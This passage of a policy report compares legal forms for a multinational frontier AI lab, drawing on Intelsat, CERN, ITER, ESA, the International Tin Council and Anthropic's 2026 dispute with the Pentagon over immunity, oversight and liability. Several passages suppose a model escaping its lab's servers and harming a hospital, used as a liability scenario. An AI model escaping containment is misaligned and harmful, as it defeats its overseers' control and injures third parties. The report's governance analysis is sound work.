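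Under the treaty, each signatory had one vote in the Meeting of Signatories, although Forethought's summary describes voting there as weighted. Only the Board used weighted voting, and it had most of the practical power. The Assembly, which the treaty called the principal organ, normally met every two years, and on general policy it could only make recommendations. A government that cared about a particular satellite contract would have had more influence through its operator than through its diplomats.

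This separation worked for a telephone business because governments did not need to approve each satellite. Copying it for a frontier AI lab would be risky, because an assembly that meets every two years and can only advise on policy could not decide whether to release a dangerous model. The founders would have to give governments binding powers over such decisions, as the Treaty of Almelo does for Urenco.

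#### What moved away from Comsat

Comsat was no longer the manager by right but a contractor, under a six-year contract with Intelsat that ran until February 1979, and it had to follow the Board's policies. A Secretary General handled the other administrative work at first but could not supervise Comsat. The Secretary General could observe Comsat's major contract negotiations but not take part in them. A Director General, who answered to the Board, then took over all management, including supervision of Comsat for the rest of its contract.

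The United States also lost influence. No member of the Board could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. Most decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, so Comsat could still block them with 40%. But a decision also passed if all but three of the governors agreed, regardless of how many votes they held.

The purchasing rules also changed. In 1964 the members had agreed to divide contracts roughly in proportion to their quotas when bids were equal in quality, price and delivery. The 1973 treaty required open international tenders and, when bids were equal, a choice that would encourage worldwide competition. National shares of the work therefore became less important as the venture became more intergovernmental. One might expect the reverse from the history of Airbus.

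The United States kept some advantages. The headquarters stayed in Washington, and the US government kept the treaty's official records. But the United States could not block an amendment to the treaty on its own. Amendments needed approval by two-thirds of the member states, together holding two-thirds of the investment, or by 85% of the states regardless of investment. Approved amendments bound every member that stayed. Such a rule would have been very useful to CERN in the 1960s, because CERN's convention requires every member to accept an amendment.

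#### Immunities arrived in stages

Although the 1964 venture had no legal personality, US presidential orders treated it as an international organization for customs, official communications and some other purposes. The orders also protected representatives of foreign governments from lawsuits over their official acts, but the American list of these privileges in the conference papers includes no immunity from lawsuits for Intelsat itself.

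The 1973 treaty exempted Intelsat from income tax and direct property tax in all its member states. It left most other immunities to a headquarters agreement with the United States and a protocol among the other members. In January 1977, *Executive Order 11966* (Ford, 1977) gave Intelsat the privileges and immunities available under a 1945 US law, including immunity from lawsuits. The protocol followed in May 1978, and Canada put it into effect in November 1981 through the *International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (INTELSAT) Privileges and Immunities Order* (Government of Canada, 1981). A new AI lab could likewise spend years with different legal protection in each member state, which would be a problem if it kept model weights or test records in several of them.

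### Why competitors attacked the treaty organization

When commercial satellites were new, a single system seemed the most efficient way to connect the world, according to *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (2005), testimony by the US Congress's audit office (GAO). Governments therefore protected Intelsat from competition. This protection became harder to justify as domestic satellite systems appeared in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. Fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's telephone business in the 1990s.

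Intelsat was exempt from tax and immune from lawsuits under competition law, even when it competed for the same customers as private companies such as PanAmSat, which had neither protection. In 1991 a US appeals court held that PanAmSat also could not sue Comsat under competition law for what Comsat did as Intelsat's American signatory.

The treaty gave rivals another reason to complain. A member that planned a separate international system first had to consult the Assembly on whether the system would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". In effect, a new company's home government had to discuss the company's plans with the owners of the company's largest competitor. The Assembly could only make recommendations, and Lyall says governments knew from the start that they had no effective sanction against a determined member. Intelsat eventually agreed to accept such harm.

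Competition also made Intelsat's public-service duties harder to fund. It had to charge everyone the same rate for the same type of service, so profits from busy routes helped support thinly used ones. Forethought argues that when competition forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries, this rule extended the cuts to poor ones, and rich countries lost interest in supporting the organization. Lyall valued the uniform rates and thought Intelsat should continue more or less as a public utility. Both accounts suggest that a lab with a duty to serve poorer countries on equal terms would need a more secure source of money than revenue from customers who can go elsewhere.

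### 2001: a private company with a treaty body beside it

In 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which called for Intelsat's full privatization, according to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004). The Act also required a public share offering to reduce the former signatories' ownership. The U.S. Code's *Title 47* now denies Comsat immunity as an Intelsat signatory, except when it carries out specific written instructions from the US government.

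Congress could not amend a treaty between more than a hundred states, but it controlled access to the American market. This gave it a powerful way to influence Intelsat from outside the organization's voting rules. Intelsat could not offer some services in the United States, such as satellite television direct to homes, until it met the Act's requirements. Congress was not the only cause of privatization, since Lyall reports that by 1995 Intelsat had discussed becoming a company.

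On 18 July 2001, Intelsat transferred almost all its assets and liabilities to Intelsat, Ltd., a new holding company in Bermuda, and that company's subsidiaries, rather than converting itself into a company. It lost its tax exemption and other privileges as a result, according to *Historical Tax Treatment of INTELSAT*. The former signatories, some of them state-owned, became shareholders. Intelsat therefore fits the description of a company with state shareholders much better after 2001 than in the 1960s.

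The new company depended heavily on the United States despite its seat in Bermuda. A subsidiary held US licences for the satellites, and Intelsat's international frequency filings moved to the US registry, according to FCC (2003), an order by the American telecoms regulator. The regulator had let the licences take effect before the share offering. In FCC (2002), it also allowed Intelsat to take over licences from Comsat, which had managed Intelsat in the 1960s and by then belonged to the defence company Lockheed Martin.

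In January 2005, within four years of privatization, four private equity firms bought out the shareholders of a system that governments had set up for all countries. Three months later the regulator decided that the buyout had diluted the former signatories' ownership enough to satisfy the ORBIT Act (SpaceNews, 2005).

Lyall warned in 1995 that turning Intelsat into a company would give one country's courts and politicians control over a service the whole world used. He asked what would happen if that country ordered the company to cut off service to another country it had a dispute with. The American order that led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026 raised a very similar problem.

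#### The limits of the remaining treaty body

The original treaty organization survived as ITSO, without the satellites. Its job is to ensure that the company keeps to "Core Principles" that include global coverage and access without discrimination, but it depends on the company's cooperation. In May 2025, when the Luxembourg operator SES was about to buy Intelsat, ITSO's Director General hoped for a joint commitment with SES to uphold the principles. ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025) described these efforts as "more aspirational rather than concrete" for the time being. SES completed the purchase that July.

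The founders of an AI lab could use the same arrangement, in which a company does the work and a small treaty body protects the public interest. Intelsat's experience suggests that the treaty body would need to control something the company depends on. For example, it could own the computing site or hold a veto over any transfer of model weights to a new owner. The founders would have to arrange this before privatization, while governments still had bargaining power.

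### Which lessons apply to an AI lab?

Intelsat's early years show that governments can start a joint project before it has legal personality if one member can act for the rest. An AI lab could do the same by letting a member's company buy the chips and sign the first contracts. The other members would then depend on that company and its home country, though many of them want a joint lab in order to avoid such dependence. They could limit the risk by having the company's mandate expire on a fixed date. Intelsat's 1964 agreement set a deadline for a report but let Comsat continue as manager while the talks ran late.

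Forethought offers Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence, and points out that the United States chose to share control even though it could have built the system alone. That is good evidence that a leading country will sometimes accept limits on its power. But the Americans wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union, and they needed other countries' consent to put ground stations on their territory. A country with the best AI models can sell access over the internet without building anything abroad. The United States also kept its early advantages in Intelsat for more than eight years, so a similar promise to renegotiate would be worth less in AI if the first few years decided who led the field.

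An AI lab that sold its services under broad immunities would probably face complaints much sooner than Intelsat did, because it would have powerful commercial rivals from its first day. Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. The lab's founders could avoid many of these complaints by selling through a separate company that paid tax and had no immunity.

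The effect of legal form on Intelsat's success and eventual privatization is much less clear. The first satellites would have been valuable under almost any form. By 2001 the Cold War had ended and many countries had opened their telecom markets to competition. A treaty organization with no immunities might have faced the same pressure from cheap cables.

Intelsat also bought its technology from contractors, so it never needed to employ the people who designed its satellites. A lab that trains its own models would have to compete for scarce researchers and keep its most valuable knowledge secret, and Intelsat's legal forms were not designed for either task. The 1964 rules generally gave every member free use, within the satellite system, of inventions made under the shared contracts. An AI lab with an equivalent rule might have to give each member a copy of its weights, and each copy would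 be another target for thieves. The lab could instead pay an outside company to train its models, much as Intelsat paid contractors for its satellites, but the company's home government could then stop the work.

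## Court rulings on immunity and the power of the host state

Intelsat's immunity mostly frustrated its competitors, but a frontier AI lab would face a wider range of opponents. A hospital might seek damages, campaigners might try to stop a training run, and the host government might want to search the servers or order the lab to cut off a customer. They can do nearly all of this to a company, but what they can do to a treaty organization depends on its treaties and on how judges interpret them.

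An organization with immunity is usually still bound by the law. A 1967 agreement, for example, put the European space control centre in Darmstadt under German law, but German courts refused to hear a claim about jobs there. That claim led to the most important European ruling on immunity.

### European judges look for another remedy

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers, worked from 1977 at the Darmstadt centre of the European Space Agency (ESA), a treaty organization, but always under contracts with outside firms. When the last contract ended in 1990, they sued ESA in a German labour court, arguing that German law on temporary staff had made them ESA employees. ESA claimed immunity. The ESA Council refused their request for a waiver in December 1992, and they lost at every level of the German courts.

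They then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had denied them access to a court. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the judges unanimously found for Germany, although the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined the complaint first, had split 17 to 15. The judges accepted that immunity has a legitimate purpose, because it protects organizations from interference by individual governments. But they treated it as a "material factor" whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights. The judges thought the men did, since they could have gone to ESA's Appeals Board, which is independent of the agency, or sued the firms that had hired them out. According to *Beer and Regan v Germany and Waite and Kennedy v Germany* (2016), no international human rights court had previously commented on this conflict between immunity and access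 to a court.

It is therefore risky for a founding treaty to grant immunity without providing for remedies. Belgium's highest court applied the test strictly in 2009, when it allowed a former employee to sue the Western European Union, a defence organization, because the organization's internal appeals body was not independent enough. But in 2013 the Strasbourg court upheld the United Nations' immunity against claims by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, even though they had no other way to bring a claim against it. That decision relied heavily on the Security Council's role in keeping the peace, which an AI lab could not invoke.

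A hospital harmed by an escaped model would be in a worse position than Waite and Kennedy were. ESA's Appeals Board hears staff disputes, and ESA's treaty provides arbitration for firms with written contracts. For other damage, a member state may take the dispute to an arbitration tribunal, so a victim without a contract has to persuade a government to act. If an AI lab had the same rules, the hospital would have to lobby its own ministers, who also help run the lab. A court could well decide that this is not a reasonable alternative to suing in a national court. Founders could avoid the problem by opening arbitration to anyone the lab harms and letting an outside body appoint the arbitrators.

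Waiver is not a reliable alternative. ESA's Council has a duty to waive immunity if immunity would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm the agency's interests, but the Council itself decides whether those conditions are met.

### American courts treat organizations like foreign governments

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, helped finance a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local residents sued the IFC in Washington over pollution. The IFC relied on a 1945 US law that gives international organizations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. According to Midpage's *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, the lower courts read this as the almost absolute immunity that foreign governments had in 1945.

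In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that a 1945 law gives international organizations the same immunity that foreign governments have today under a 1976 law, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corp*. The 1976 law allows lawsuits over commercial activities with a sufficient connection to the United States. President Ford used the 1945 law to give Intelsat its immunity, so a competitor could probably sue a similar organization today over how it sells its services.

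Founders can still obtain stronger protection through the organization's charter. *Immunity of International Organizations*, an analysis by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, notes that the ruling applies unless the charter grants wider immunity. The United States would have to accept that charter, which is much easier to arrange if the country is a member.

The Gujarat residents lost. The lower courts dismissed the case again because it was essentially about events in India, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it again in 2022. The Supreme Court's earlier ruling is therefore a bigger threat to a lab's sales in America than to its research in Europe. If an American customer sued over a contract for model access, the lab could hardly deny that the activity was commercial.

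A claim over an accident would be harder to bring in a US court. In 2017 a US appeals court ruled that a man in Maryland could not sue Ethiopia for infecting his computer with spyware, because part of the wrong had taken place abroad. An American hospital could face the same objection if it sued over damage caused by a model that had escaped from servers in Finland. It would have to connect the damage to the lab's commercial activity instead. US courts decide whether an activity is commercial by its nature rather than its purpose, so they might count training a model as commercial even at a non-profit lab, because private companies also train models for profit.

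### The attempts to stop CERN's collider

Before CERN switched on its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics feared that it would create microscopic black holes that would grow and swallow the Earth. The collider has now run for years without this happening. But the critics' legal difficulties had little to do with the quality of their physics, so people with a much stronger case against an AI lab might face the same obstacles. The table is based on the legal analysis in *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), with later results added.

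| Court | What the critics wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | An order against CERN itself | The court dismissed the case because CERN was immune |
| Germany | An order making the German government use its CERN membership to prevent full-power operation | The critics lost, and the Constitutional Court turned down their complaint in 2010 |
| European Court of Human Rights | Emergency measures to halt the start | The court refused in a short email that gave no reasons |
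| Hawaii | An environmental impact statement from the US government, which had helped to fund the collider | The judge dismissed the case in 2008, and an appeal failed in 2010 |

In two of these cases, opponents of the collider tried to stop it by suing a government that supported CERN. In Hawaii, Judge Helen Gillmor held that American money and participation did not bring the collider under US environmental law. The appeals court added that the United States was only an observer at CERN and had no control over it. Germany had one vote in CERN's Council, so even if a German court had ordered the government to vote against the collider, the other members could have outvoted it.

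Johnson says that French or Swiss courts would clearly have had jurisdiction over CERN if not for its treaties with the two countries. CERN must instead offer private parties arbitration or a similar procedure. No critic seems to have asked for this, and Johnson suspects that it would have been pointless because CERN controlled the form of the procedure. Arbitration over a catastrophic risk would also have to be quick. An AI lab's treaty could name an emergency arbitrator with the power to pause a training run for a few days while a tribunal hears the evidence.

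#### How an American court might have reached CERN

Johnson argued that CERN had no immunity in American courts in 2009. The obstacle to suing it there was personal jurisdiction, a court's authority over a defendant from elsewhere. The US Constitution requires the defendant to have "minimum contacts" with the state where the court sits. CERN had created such contacts because it could not afford all the computers it needed and so spread the analysis of collider data around the world. About a quarter went to American sites, and half of that went to Fermilab in Illinois. Johnson concluded that a court in Illinois could hear a case against CERN.

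An AI lab that rented American data centres or sold access to American customers would have similar contacts. The argument is weaker now than in 2009, because in 2017 the Supreme Court required a clear connection between a defendant's activities in a state and the specific claim. A US president could also grant an organization immunity under the 1945 law. A claimant who won would still have trouble enforcing an American court's order in Geneva, although the court could order Fermilab to stop helping.

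The claimants would then need to give the court a reason to intervene before any harm occurred. American judges rarely forbid something merely because it is risky, but Johnson found exceptions. In 1946 a federal appeals court considered a coal mine that might cause a landslide onto a railway. The judges wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds", and favoured an injunction even though the chance of a slide hitting a passing train was small.

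Under one version of the American test for a preliminary injunction, claimants must raise serious questions and show that they would suffer much more without an order than the defendant would suffer with one. The second requirement would be easy to meet, because the end of the world clearly outweighs a delay in physics research. Whether the questions are serious would be harder to decide. A judge could not check the physics, and Johnson points out that almost every expert had a personal stake, fearing for either their career or their life.

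A judge might find an AI case somewhat easier, since a failed safety test or a record of an earlier escape is more concrete than a disputed calculation about black holes. But the best evidence would be in the lab's own files, and if those were inviolable, the claimants might never obtain it.

### ITER obeys its host's nuclear safety law

China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed an agreement in 2006 to found ITER, which is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. They gave the organization immunities, but Article 14 of the agreement requires it to observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, health and the environment. ITER therefore needs French licences, and French nuclear inspectors visit its site.

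A host state's regulators can halt part of a treaty organization's work. In January 2022 France's nuclear safety authority refused to lift a "hold point", a stage that ITER could not pass without its consent. ITER wanted to start welding together sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, which would have been very hard to undo. The authority wanted better evidence about radiation shielding, the weight the building's foundations could bear, and sections whose edges did not fit together as designed. None of ITER's members, including the United States and China, could overrule it. Later that year ITER announced that some components needed extensive repairs, so starting the welding early might have made matters worse.

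Under the treaty, France probably has fewer means of enforcement against ITER than against a French company, since it could not simply prosecute an immune organization. But a regulator that controls the licence rarely needs to prosecute. ITER cannot operate its reactor without that licence, and it also depends on France for electricity and roads.

#### Could an AI lab accept the same clause?

A treaty for an AI lab could require it to follow the host state's law on AI safety and admit named inspectors. This would remove one of the strongest objections to the treaty form, that immunity would free a hazardous lab from public regulation. But these provisions would be less effective than they are at ITER if the founders copied ITER's wording.

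Nuclear law requires permission at specific stages. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks and report serious incidents, but not to obtain a licence before a training run. It also exempts models built solely for scientific research. A lab that never released anything could therefore comply with the Act and still have an accident inside its own network. The founders would have to write such hold points into the treaty or its annexes, for example before a training run above a certain size or after a model fails a containment test.

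The founders would also have to decide whose regulator to trust. France has dozens of nuclear reactors of its own, so it would harm itself if it changed nuclear law just to put pressure on ITER. But a country whose only frontier lab is the joint one could write a rule that affects nobody else. The founders could limit the clause requiring the lab to obey the host's law to rules that apply equally to private developers, and require the lab to comply while arbitrators hear any complaint. In the EU, the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which is some protection against a self-interested host. A treaty should still state explicitly that the Commission's inspectors may enter, because a general promise to obey the law might not override the inviolability of the lab's premises.

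### State ownership gives a company little immunity

Government ownership does not make a company immune in that government's own courts, but it may allow the company to claim the state's immunity abroad. American law treats a company as part of a foreign state if the state owns a majority of its shares, or if the company is an "organ" of the state, which usually means it performs a public task on the government's behalf. A company registered in a third country does not qualify.

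In *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003), the US Supreme Court made it harder for companies to claim immunity through state ownership. Farm workers from Latin America had sued over a pesticide, and Dole brought in two Israeli chemical companies that Israel had owned through other companies. The court held that the state must itself own a majority of a company's shares, so a subsidiary of a state-owned company does not qualify. It also held that the state must own those shares when the suit is filed, and Israel had given up control by then.

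*Dole* undermined an earlier ruling about a multinational venture. In October 1994 an aircraft made by ATR crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board. ATR was a GIE, the form of joint venture Airbus first used, and its two equal members were a French and an Italian manufacturer, each controlled by its government. A trial judge and then a federal appeals court treated ATR as part of a foreign state. They added the French and Italian interests together and counted ownership through intermediate companies. *Dole* rules out counting ownership through intermediate companies, but the justices did not decide whether several states can combine their shares, so some courts may still allow that.

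Most structures in use today would fail the *Dole* test. The three governments in Airbus hold only about a quarter of its shares, and they hold them through state-owned firms. European XFEL's member governments designate other bodies as shareholders. A lab could still argue that it was an organ of its governments, particularly if a treaty gave it a public mission, but it would have to do so in each case.

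A company that qualifies would also gain only modest protection, because it has no immunity for most commercial activity in the United States. The Roselawn families could still sue ATR, but only in federal court and without a jury. Avoiding a jury could affect the result, since defendants often fear juries after a disaster, but this is much weaker than the protection that CERN has in Geneva.

### What a government can order a company to do

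A home government needs a court less than a private claimant does, because it can use its own legal powers. The US government's dispute with Anthropic shows how many such powers it has. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, had used Anthropic's Claude models on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to drop those two restrictions.

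On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make it supply its models without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives these details in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military.

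Anthropic brought two cases because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August the California court held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand and gone beyond what the relevant law allowed. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

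According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she did not think openly enforcing contract terms was the kind of risk the law covers.

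On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court is likely to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, while the California ruling still blocks the parallel designation.

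#### Would a treaty organization have been safer?

Immunity would protect a lab from some of these measures but not others. The table covers a hypothetical treaty organization with its seat in the United States and privileges like CERN's.

| Measure | What happened to Anthropic | What a treaty organization could expect |
|---|---|---|
| The government refuses to buy from the lab | The Pentagon cancelled its contracts | The same, since immunity does not oblige anyone to buy |
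| The government tells contractors to avoid the lab | Hegseth did so, and the California court found it unlawful | Little protection, because the order binds the contractors |
| Export controls cut off foreign users | Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026 | Some protection if the headquarters agreement covers exports, but American suppliers would still have to obey |
| The government compels the lab to supply a model | Hegseth threatened this | Strong protection, because courts could not ordinarily enforce the order |
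| Police search the lab | No search | Strong protection, because they would need the lab's consent |

The designation is weaker evidence for the treaty form than the threat to compel supply, because most of the designation's pressure came from the government's power as a customer, which it could also use against CERN. A founder worried about being compelled to supply the government should want either immunity or a treaty in which the host promises not to use such powers.

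Anthropic could also ask a judge to protect it from its own government, and one judge did. A treaty organization might lack that advantage. In a dispute with its host, it usually has to rely on arbitration under the headquarters agreement or on diplomatic pressure from its other members. Those members may be more powerful than any judge, but they may also have reasons to avoid a quarrel. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one private company. The court might have found it harder to say that about an organization that belonged to seven governments.

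European governments can also give orders to companies. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a Cold War-era law to give itself power to block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker registered in the Netherlands. It suspended the order in November, after China restricted exports of Nexperia's chips and carmakers began to run short. China's leverage came from its control of factories and exports, since the owner's shares gave it no way to stop the Dutch minister. Governments that buy shares in an AI lab are unlikely to be protected from the lab's home state by their votes either. A treaty between the governments could require the home state to obtain the others' consent before it uses emergency powers over the lab.

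### Joint Undertakings: open to lawsuits, closed to searches

EuroHPC's founding regulation gives it the protection that EU institutions have. National police may not search its premises, its archives are inviolable, and a national authority needs permission from the EU's Court of Justice to seize its property. Outsiders can still sue it. The EU courts in Luxembourg hear claims for damages against a Joint Undertaking such as EuroHPC and can suspend its decisions while a case continues.

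This may be the best available combination for a lab that several countries share, because claimants can go to court and the host government's police cannot enter the premises. A member of the public would still struggle to stop a dangerous project through the EU courts in Luxembourg. Anyone who challenges a decision addressed to somebody else normally has to show that it affects them directly and individually, which is hard to do when the risk threatens everybody equally.

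The protection also covers only the Joint Undertaking. A gigafactory consortium of ordinary companies remains subject to national police and regulators, even though EuroHPC selected it. The European Future AI Lab would be too if its founders register it as a national non-profit. An investigator who wanted a model's weights would then apply for an ordinary search warrant.

### Would model weights count as archives?

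No court appears to have decided whether a model's weights are part of an organization's inviolable archives, but the argument that they are is fairly strong. Treaties usually define archives broadly, and modern definitions tend to include electronic data. Weights are data that the organization creates and stores as part of its official work. Protecting them would also serve the rule's purpose, which is to keep a host state from learning an organization's secrets or taking control of its work.

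A European case supports this reading. In July 2016 Slovenian police investigating the country's central bank seized paper documents, computers and electronic files, some of which belonged to the archives of the European Central Bank. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2020 that Slovenia had broken EU law. It interpreted "archives" to include documents in any medium, wherever they are, so electronic files on a national bank's computers could qualify.

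The host state's lawyers could argue in response that weights are a working product, more like a centrifuge than an archive, which records what an organization has done. They might add that governments grant immunities so that an organization can do its job, which does not include keeping a dangerous model from the police. A court might be receptive to this argument after an accident.

A lab might also lose protection for copies of its weights that it shares with a cloud company or a national laboratory. In a 1980s case about the International Tin Council, Britain's highest court decided that documents lost their protection once the organization's officers had properly passed them to outsiders. Founders can avoid most of this uncertainty by listing weights, training data and logs in the treaty's definition of archives. They should also say which inspectors may see this material, or inspectors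 could be denied evidence of an accident under the same clause.

Even perfect wording would not stop soldiers or police from taking the hardware. The ruling against Slovenia came more than four years after the search. A host state that seized a frontier model could copy the weights in hours and use them long after it had apologized and returned the disks. The other members would have a good legal claim, but a ruling would come far too late to keep the weights secret.

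Technical measures could protect the lab from its host better than another treaty clause. The lab could encrypt its stored weights and divide the keys among several members, so a government that seized the disks could not read them. It could also keep a copy in a second country, so the host could not end the project by closing one site. Neither measure fully protects a model while it is running, because the processors need the weights in usable form. Dividing the keys also carries a risk, because if every keyholder has to agree before the lab can load a model, one government can halt the work by withholding its key, even if the voting rules give it no veto.

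## Who pays for damage: failed organizations, damage claims and liability rules

If a hospital gets past a lab's immunity and wins its case, but the lab owes more than it owns, the hospital's lawyers will try to collect from the governments behind the lab. Two treaty organizations, one that traded tin and one that was to build weapons, left large unpaid claims when they collapsed. In the 1980s, British judges and a panel of arbitrators reached opposite conclusions about whether the member states had to pay.

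### The International Tin Council

The International Tin Council, based in London, was made up of 23 states, including Britain, and the European Economic Community. To keep the price of tin within an agreed range, its manager bought tin for a stockpile when the price fell and sold some when the price rose. According to Hansard (1985), the record of the British Parliament, the members' initial contributions in cash or metal were equivalent to 19,666 tonnes of tin, worth about £139 million at £7,084 a tonne. Britain had put in £8 million.

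The Council could also borrow money and buy tin for later delivery, so it could owe far more than its members had paid in. When it stopped trading on 24 October 1985, its gross commitments exceeded £800 million, according to Hansard (1986). An AI lab that signed long contracts for chips and electricity could end up in the same position even if it never had an accident.

Britain offered to pay its share of the debts and called on the other members to do the same, but talks with the banks and metal brokers had broken down by March 1986. Britain was also the host state, and a minister told the House of Lords that April that the headquarters agreement obliged it to keep respecting the Council's immunities (Hansard 1986). The English courts also received a petition to wind up the Council like a bankrupt company, but the judges decided that they had no power to do so (ICLR). The Council's creditors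 therefore could not use this procedure to force an orderly sale of its remaining assets, as a company's creditors can.

#### Why the members did not have to pay

The creditors then sued the member states and lost at every level. On 26 October 1989, all five judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, dismissed their appeals in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989). The table gives the creditors' four arguments and the answers of Lord Templeman, one of the five.

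| The creditors' argument | Lord Templeman's answer |
|---|---|
| The Council was only a name under which its members traded | A British order of 1972 gave it the legal capacities of a corporation, so it was a separate person |
| Members were liable alongside it, as in the "mixed entities" that French, German and Scottish law recognize | In England only the parties to a contract are liable on it, and the members were not parties |
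| International law makes members liable unless the founding treaty clearly disclaims this | Nobody had produced plausible evidence of such a rule, and English courts could not enforce it anyway |
| The Council signed contracts as its members' agent | The 1972 order let it sign for itself |

According to a Council of Europe case summary, the Court of Appeal found in 1988 that the contracts were commercial, so state immunity would not have protected the members if the creditors had shown them to be liable. A waiver of immunity would therefore have helped the creditors little.

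Lord Templeman also worried that if the creditors won, each would in practice collect the full amount from Britain, the host state, which would then have to negotiate with 22 other states and the Community for reimbursement. A government thinking of hosting an AI lab should consider this risk, because if the members have to cover the lab's debts, claimants will probably start with the host, whose courts and bank accounts are closest.

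He had little sympathy for the creditors, because lenders and traders know that they deal with a corporation at their own risk unless its members give them guarantees. That is reasonable for a bank, but a hospital attacked by a lab's model would have had no chance to ask for a guarantee beforehand. The contract reasoning does not strictly apply to the hospital, since its claim would not depend on a contract. However, the hospital would still face the first answer in the table. If the lab is a separate legal person, the hospital must show that a member government itself did something wrong.

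Lord Griffiths agreed with the result "with regret", because he thought the creditors had suffered a "grave injustice". He believed that when Parliament first let international organizations operate under English law, it would have found it unthinkable for member governments to leave one without money to honour its contracts. In his view the just solution was for the members to pay in proportion to their contributions to the stockpile.

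The member governments paid part of the debt. The creditors accepted £182.5 million, payable on 30 March 1990, with Britain contributing up to £31.79 million, according to Hansard (1990). That is less than a quarter of the gross commitments, though the creditors' losses were smaller than those commitments because tin backed part of them. Governments with no legal duty to pay may therefore still do so to protect their reputations. But the creditors waited more than four years and had to take what the members offered.

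### The Westland arbitration

In 1975 Egypt, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates founded the Arab Organization for Industrialization (AOI) to develop a joint arms industry. The British manufacturer Westland agreed to produce helicopters with it through a joint company. After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, the three Gulf states declared the AOI liquidated, while Egypt passed its own laws to keep it going. Westland lost the helicopter business and started arbitration against the AOI, the joint company and all four states.

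In the International Chamber of Commerce's *Westland Helicopters Ltd And Arab Organization For Industrialization* (1984), the arbitrators held the organization's four member states liable. They reasoned that people who go into business together are normally liable for its debts, and that the founding documents did not exclude this. According to a commentary published as *Westland Helicopters Ltd v Arab Organization for Industrialization* (2016), this was the first case in which anyone had to rule on whether states were responsible for an organization's wrongful acts. The House of Lords later started from the opposite assumption, that members owe nothing unless some law or contract makes them liable.

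The arbitrators also found that the arbitration clause in Westland's contract bound the AOI's member states, which had not signed the contract. According to a commentary on the later Swiss appeal, *Arab Organization for Industrialization and others v Westland Helicopters Ltd* (2016), the arbitrators found that the members had agreed to arbitration through the AOI's constitution. Egypt challenged the award in Switzerland, where the arbitrators sat. A Geneva court annulled the award as far as it concerned Egypt, and the Federal Supreme Court upheld the annulment on 19 July 1988. The AOI was legally independent of its members, so its signature on an arbitration clause did not commit Egypt.

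The annulment covered only Egypt, so it did not settle whether members are liable for an organization's debts. But the annulment makes Westland a weak precedent for claimants. Even if an arbitrator believes member states should pay, a claimant first has to bring them before the arbitrator. An AI lab's treaty could solve this with one sentence in which the members accept arbitration of claims against the lab.

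The AOI's breakup also left a dispute about which organization owed the money. In *Westland Helicopters Ltd v. Arab Organization for Industrialization* (1994), an English court considered whether the body Egypt had continued was the same legal entity the four states had created. Members of a frontier lab could also fall out, so their treaty should state who keeps the weights, the chips and the debts if some of them leave.

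### When international law makes members pay

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted a set of articles on the responsibility of international organizations in 2011. They are not a treaty, and lawyers disagree about how much of the text reflects existing law. Under the articles, a state is not responsible for what an organization does merely because it is a member. It becomes responsible if it:

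- accepts responsibility towards the injured party, or leads that party to rely on it;
- knowingly helps the organization to break international law, or directs, controls or coerces it into doing so;
- uses the organization to get around one of its own international obligations.

The last rule could matter for AI, because a state that had promised not to build a certain kind of weapon could not escape that promise by having the joint lab build it. But a government does not become responsible just by voting in the lab's council under the normal rules.

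If a member has accepted responsibility, the articles presume that the victim must turn to the organization first. Under the articles, members should also take the steps that the organization's rules require to give it the means to pay. This helps the organization ask its members for money but gives the victim no direct claim against them. The clause in CERN's Convention that divides a deficit among the members if CERN dissolves has much the same effect.

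For a hospital, the articles' bigger limitation is that they cover only breaches of international law. A careless training run that damages a private hospital's records may break only national negligence law. Founders who want victims to be able to claim against the member states will have to create that right themselves.

#### The Space Liability Convention

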